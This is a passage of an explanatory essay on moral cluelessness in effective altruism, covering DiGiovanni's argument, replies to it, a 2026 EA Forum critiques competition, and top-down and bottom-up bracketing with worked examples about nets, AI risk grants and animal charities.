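### Whether a longer future is a better one

Preventing extinction does good only if the future it preserves is good on balance. Doubt about that is partly axiological cluelessness, or ignorance about what is valuable. Even if we knew everything that was going to happen, we might not know how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering.

The illustration above assumed that each future life is good. If the average future life were slightly bad, worth −0.1 on a scale where a good life is worth 1, cutting the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁹ would be as bad as losing a million good lives. People who give suffering more weight than happiness are more likely to reach this view. The commenter who compared longtermist projects to PlayPumps mentions such a view as one reason to doubt that many of those projects do good.

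Work on AI risk is harder to evaluate than work on asteroids because an AI takeover might leave behind a civilization of AIs, whose lives could be good or bad, whereas an asteroid might leave nothing. A donor then has to compare two futures rather than one future with nothing.

Donors can avoid part of this doubt by choosing Greaves's other kind of project, which tries to improve the future on the assumption that humanity survives. They then don't have to decide whether survival is good, but they still need to know which changes would be improvements and how to bring them about. Unawareness affects those judgments as much as it affects AI control.

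### Three replies to DiGiovanni

MacAskill and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares have both argued that unknown effects cancel out. On their view, if we have no idea whether these effects are good or bad on balance, we should treat the good and the bad as equal and decide based on what we know. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which side is larger doesn't make the two exactly equal. Each consideration we discover is also evidence about the ones we haven't discovered, and this evidence conflicts.

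The cancellation would have to be very precise. Suppose the unknown effects, good or bad, are a thousand times as large as the known benefit. If they have a 50.1% chance of being bad, their expected value is 1,000 × 0.499 − 1,000 × 0.501 = −2, which outweighs the known benefit of 1. Someone who believes in cancellation must therefore explain why the chance is so close to 50%. Greaves could point to exact counterparts in the road-crossing case, but nobody has shown that they exist for AI risk work.

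Lewis's reply, that our guesses are at least slightly better than chance, doesn't depend on any symmetry. DiGiovanni accepts that success at short-term forecasting is some evidence for this, but he says that biases in which possibilities occur to us are evidence against it, and that it is unclear how to weigh the two. The reply is stronger for AI work than for bed nets, because some of the relevant questions, such as whether companies become less careful once they have control measures, will be answered within years. The question of whether a human future is better than an AI one will not be answered that soon.

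Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objects that everyday choices share the difficulty, since nobody can list every outcome of changing jobs, yet we aren't clueless about whether to do it. DiGiovanni thinks the difference is one of degree, with a natural threshold. Past that threshold, a comparison between options fails because it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Taking a painkiller for a headache falls short of the threshold, because every reasonable way of filling in the details favors it. But someone who wants what is best for everyone who will ever live may be one discovery away from reversing their view. For example, they might want to speed up superintelligence so that it could protect us from other dangers, until they learn about the problem of aligning AI.

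This answer is consistent, but it commits DiGiovanni to a lot. In *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a thread on the effective altruism website EA Forum, someone asked him whether he had ever done anything that was justified by its total consequences, and he replied that he thought not. Another participant compared giving $10 million to 100 useful researchers with killing them and spending the money on torture. DiGiovanni agreed that we should choose the grants, but not because we know their total consequences are better.

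Richard Chappell, who made a similar objection to Mogensen, thinks such answers resemble radical scepticism. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), he argues that if we gave up every belief we couldn't prove to a sceptic's satisfaction, we would have almost none left. That is a good reason not to demand proof that AI work does good. It helps less in deciding whether the work does more good than harm, because people who share the same evidence and are not sceptics in general also disagree about this. Rejecting torture doesn't settle the question either. As DiGiovanni points out in the thread, preventing AI misalignment looks clearly better than studying an obscure branch of philosophy only if we already think its consequences are better.

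### The critiques competition of 2026

In June 2026 the EA Forum invited essays attacking or answering DiGiovanni's argument. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered up to $50,000 for one that changed the debate. The Forum received 76 entries. Aldred (2026), in *Results*, reported on 29 August that the judges had awarded the ordinary prizes but not the large one, because no entry had significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is not very strong evidence that the argument is sound, since two of the three judges were DiGiovanni and Mogensen.

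In his first-place essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley accepts the premises for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim X is true, so your representor includes probabilities for it from below 1% to above 99%. You can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. Neither gamble beats saving one life for certain on every probability function in your representor. But if you toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles, you save 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X, so the coin toss does beat it on every function. You can therefore justifiably prefer one action to another.

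More generally, under standard assumptions, if an action is not the best available on any function, some random mixture of the alternatives is better on all of them. Thornley thinks that giving $5 to Make-A-Wish is such an action, because no amount of reflection could show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. One reader replied that this shows only that $5 isn't strictly better, since a cent might make no difference, in which case the three amounts tie.

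Thornley advises choosing an action that is better than every alternative on at least one function. The AI grant in the illustration could pass this test, but so could an action that is best on a function where the grant loses 3 million lives. In a similar example from one of the judges, staying at a relatively responsible AI lab might be best on one function and terrible on another, where it would be best to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. Thornley's argument seriously challenges the claim that we can never prefer any action, but a donor can't use it to determine whether AI risk work does more good than harm.

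Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) argues against the maximality rule, under which a single dissenting function can turn a clear preference into no preference at all. Vinding would instead let preferences come in degrees. One of his suggested measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the illustration, the grant's range has a midpoint of 3.5 million lives and a half-width of 6.5 million, so the grant scores 3.5 / 6.5, or about 0.54, against an action worth exactly zero. Nets score only 1 / 10, or 0.1.

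This matches the common feeling that the case for AI work is uncertain but better than a toss-up. But if the worst case were a loss of 10 million lives instead of 3 million, the grant's score would fall to zero. One judge doubted that anyone knows the edges of their representor well enough to use such a measure.

Vinding suggests that research to improve our estimates might score well, and Greaves ends her talk by calling for more research. DiGiovanni doubts that such research is clearly worthwhile. Suppose it would lead you to a project worth +1 on every function, and that without it you would have done something worth between −10 and +10. The project is better than doing nothing, but it is not better on every function than what you would otherwise have done. By the maximality rule, you then have no reason to do the research. DiGiovanni calls this picture oversimplified, and it depends on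 the maximality rule, which Vinding rejects.

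## Setting aside the effects one cannot judge

A donor who has no idea how malaria nets affect the far future still knows that they help the children who sleep under them. Many people think this is reason enough to give. Greaves rejected the policy of ignoring whatever we can't estimate, but Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and a fourth author have since turned it into an exact rule in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025).

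Under this rule, called bracketing, you base your decision on the effects you can judge and set aside those you are clueless about. How far in the future an effect lies does not matter. You would still count the distant nuclear explosion in Greaves's button example, but you would set aside an effect due next week if you couldn't tell whether it was good or bad.

A donor can use bracketing to choose nets while remaining clueless about whether nets have the better total consequences. In the 2026 competition, Tremlett and Aldred treated bracketing as the benchmark, so a new solution could win the large prize only if the judges thought it as promising as approaches like bracketing.

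### Two versions of the rule

Both versions treat the value of an outcome as the sum of the values at different locations, which the paper calls beneficiaries. A beneficiary might be a person, a short period of someone's life, or a region of space and time. You can judge which of two actions is better for a group of beneficiaries if the functions in your representor don't disagree about it. Otherwise you are clueless about that group.

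The paper's main example is Mogensen's choice between nets and Make-A-Wish. Future generations are worth −100 if natural resources run out and +50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if you give to Make-A-Wish. Suppose it is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if you give to nets. (The paper uses 0.3 to 0.8, but then nets are never better than Make-A-Wish for future generations, so you wouldn't be clueless about the long-run comparison.) Nets are therefore worth between 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −70 and 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 50 = +20 to future generations.

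| Beneficiary | Nets | Make-A-Wish | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | Nets |
| Sick child with a wish | 0 | 1 | Make-A-Wish |
| Future generations | −70 to +20 | 5 | Unclear |
| All three together | −60 to +30 | 6 | Unclear |

In bottom-up bracketing, you consider the beneficiaries one at a time. You can judge which donation is better for each child, but not which is better for future generations, so you set future generations aside. You then add up the expected value for the remaining beneficiaries, and nets come out ahead by 10 to 1.

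In top-down bracketing, you start with every group whose total you can judge, and keep only those you couldn't enlarge without becoming clueless. You prefer an action if it is at least as good for all of the groups you kept and better for at least one. Here you can judge each child alone and the two children together, but adding future generations to any group makes its total unclear. You therefore keep only the group of both children, and nets are again better by 10 to 1.

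### Nets, AI risk and animals

Kollin and colleagues think most real choices resemble this one. We can usually judge what is better for at least some people in the near future, but usually not for people in the distant future. Bracketing therefore supports neartermism, the view that we should prioritize by effects on present and soon-to-exist beings.

Longtermists can answer that some events, such as human extinction or the creation of a benevolent superintelligence, would determine the course of the future and make it easier to evaluate. The paper argues that we would still need to know whether our actions make those events more likely. For example, reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and lead to a first strike, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon.

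But an AI disaster could also kill people who are alive now. In the earlier illustration, a $5,500 grant for AI risk work might cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁹ or raise it by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If extinction would come soon enough to kill the 8 billion people alive today, and we count nobody else, the grant's expected effect is between −2.4 lives (8 × 10⁹ × −3 × 10⁻¹⁰) and +8 lives (8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁹). Leaving out future generations makes the stakes far smaller, but it doesn't settle whether the grant does more good than harm.

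The same money spent on nets saves about one child, and both versions of bracketing favor the nets. Under the bottom-up version, you set everyone else aside because the grant might slightly raise or slightly lower their chance of survival. Under the top-down version, you keep groups made up of the child and up to about a billion other people, because the grant saves at most one life per billion people. Nets are at least as good for every such group.

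The answer changes if you can rule out that the grant does harm. Saving one life in expectation takes a cut in risk of 1 / (8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. If every function in your representor assigned the grant a bigger cut than that, it would do more good than saving one life, even without counting future generations. Bracketing alone therefore doesn't rule out AI risk work.

Because of unawareness, DiGiovanni doubts that any known project passes this test. He also expects, less confidently, that a project that did pass would help the beneficiaries whose outcomes we can judge less than the best animal welfare work would. Farmed animals in the next few years may be among these beneficiaries, so animal charities compete with nets as well as with AI work.

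Animal charities have side effects too. Clifton's example is a campaign to reduce the consumption of animal products. It spares farmed animals, but farms occupy land where wild animals would otherwise live. If wild animals mostly have bad lives, fewer farms could mean more suffering. If we can judge the effects on farmed and wild animals separately but not together, then some of the groups we keep favor the campaign and others oppose it, so top-down bracketing gives no verdict.

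Bed nets raise a similar question, because the children they save may go on to eat meat. If we can judge that this harms farmed animals, we have to count the harm. Bracketing does not justify a donor in ignoring indirect effects in general.

### Statewise dominance

The two versions can disagree. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim X is true, so its probability p could be anything from 0 to 1. Two actions affect three people as follows:

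| | If X is true | If X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1, 10 and 0 (total 11) | 1, 0 and 10 (total 11) |
| Action B | 0, 0 and 20 (total 20) | 0, 20 and 0 (total 20) |

The first person is better off by 1 with A. For the second person, A is worth 10p and B is worth 20(1 − p), so A is better only if p is above 2/3. For the third person, A is better only if p is below 1/3. Under bottom-up bracketing, you set the second and third people aside and choose A, even though B has the higher total whether or not X is true.

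This violates statewise dominance, the principle that you should prefer an action if its total value is at least as high in every possible state of the world and higher in at least one. Top-down bracketing favors B, because you can judge the total for all three people together. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. Top-down bracketing agrees with your judgment whenever you can judge which action has the better total consequences.

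*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay written for the competition, defends choosing A. Given what you know, the other two people have no reason to prefer either action, so only the first would have grounds to object to your choice. The essay concludes that the first person's interest should decide.

The essay supports this with the example of an infinite line of people, one at each whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone becomes 100 units better off, there is still exactly one person at every level. Someone who looks only at the levels will see no improvement, although everyone has gained. This is a good reason to keep track of individuals when populations are infinite, but it doesn't show that totals mislead us about three people.

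Choosing A is also awkward because you know that learning whether X is true would change your mind. Either answer would let you judge the effects on all three people, and bottom-up bracketing would then favor B.

### Rankings that go in a circle

Both versions have trouble with some choices among three options. Here there are two people, and the probability of X could again be anything:

| | If X is true | If X is false |
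|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 and 2 | 2 and 10 |
| Option B | 1 and 20 | 1 and 2 |
| Option C | 0 and 10 | 0 and 20 |

When you compare A with B, you can judge only the effect on the first person, who does better with A. The same is true of B and C, where the first person does better with B. But when you compare C with A, you can judge the effects on both people, and C has the higher total whether or not X is true. So A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

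Some philosophers think that "better than" cannot go in a circle because of what the words mean. Kollin and colleagues reply that their ranking can be about what to choose rather than what is better. They would rule out an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. This rules out none of the three, so you may choose any of them.

A more practical worry is that a circular ranking could lead you to give something up for nothing. Suppose you have A, and someone offers to swap it for A-minus, which is slightly worse for everyone. If you refuse, you can swap A for B, and if you refuse that too, you can swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, you would take C at the last step, so you would take B at the step before. Your first choice is then between A-minus and B. Bracketing ranks A-minus higher, so you accept it, although you could have kept A by refusing every swap.

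The authors avoid this by discarding any plan that does worse on total consequences than another plan you could carry out, then comparing the remaining plans as wholes. This rules out both A-minus and keeping A to the end, because you could get C instead. That leaves B and C, and bracketing favors B.

This solves the problem, but it means choosing B over A-minus even though bracketing ranks A-minus above B in a direct choice between the two. The authors are not confident that this is the best solution. They suspect that it sometimes fails to recommend gathering information that would let you judge the effects on more beneficiaries, even when gathering it seems clearly right.

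### Who or what the beneficiaries are

In June 2025, before the paper appeared, DiGiovanni had raised a more basic objection, that the verdict on nets depends on how you group their effects. If you say that nets clearly save lives and that you are clueless about their other effects, you will favor nets. But you could instead pick out one possible future full of happy people, say that nets make it less likely by raising the risk of extinction, and declare yourself clueless about everything else. You would then oppose nets.

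Top-down bracketing prevents you from picking a convenient group, because you have to consider every group that you can judge but can't enlarge and still judge. You still have to decide what the beneficiaries are. If they are people, bracketing may rarely give a verdict, since even small acts change who is born. Funding nets is better for one group, the happy people who will exist only if you fund them, and worse for another, the happy people who will exist only if you don't.

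Regions of space and time avoid this conflict. A patch of land a thousand years from now might contain a happy person whichever charity you choose. You can't judge which choice is better for that patch, so you set it aside. Clifton thinks donors are more likely to get an answer by considering regions than by considering people, but admits that regions don't seem to matter morally.

*Impartial Partially* prefers to judge effects person by person, because people are the ones whose lives go well or badly. A reader of the essay responded with an example in which you can have a snack only by leaving broken glass in the ground that will probably injure someone in a hundred years. Your choice will also change the chance of a long dictatorship, and you don't know in which direction. The dictatorship could matter more to the injured person than the glass does, so you can't judge which choice is better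 for them overall. You therefore set that person aside and eat the snack. This seems wrong, because the only effects you can judge are a snack and a nasty injury.

The essay's author suggested that the beneficiaries could be moments in people's lives, so that the injury would count separately. DiGiovanni thinks this brings back the earlier conflict, because our choices also determine which moments exist.

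He also doubts that a verdict from bracketing should carry as much weight as one reached when the far effects cancel out, because we still care about those effects and have reasons on both sides that we can't weigh. Impartial Partially replies that we happily save a life even when the far effects have an exactly even chance of being wonderful or terrible. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because in that case we know that the expected far effects are zero, and a clueless donor doesn't know that.

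### Uncertainty between moral views

Donors may also be unsure which moral view is right. A common response is to score each action on every view and average the scores, weighted by your confidence in each. Suppose you are 90% confident in a view that counts only total consequences, on which kicking a puppy could be worth anything from −100 to +100, and 10% confident in ordinary morality, on which it is worth −1. The average then runs from −90.1 to +89.9, so you can't say that you shouldn't kick the puppy.

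In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni applies top-down bracketing to moral views rather than to beneficiaries. You set aside the view that leaves you clueless and follow the views that give a verdict, so you leave the puppy alone. The result can depend on how you count views, for instance whether you treat an ethics of honesty and loyalty as one view or two.

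DiGiovanni thinks this rule plausibly supports neartermism, because bracketing over beneficiaries is one of the views that can yield a verdict. But some donors also have some confidence in a view with precise credences about the far future. That view yields a verdict too, often in favor of longtermist work, and the numbers at stake are far larger. DiGiovanni grants that following the view with precise credences is not obviously unreasonable, but he finds the reasons for such credences too weak to let those numbers dominate.

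He tentatively suggests that the answer may depend on the choice. Devoting a career to longtermist work could mean giving up a lot of good in the near term. But if a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needs advice, giving it takes little away from near-term causes, so you should give the advice that the longtermist views recommend.
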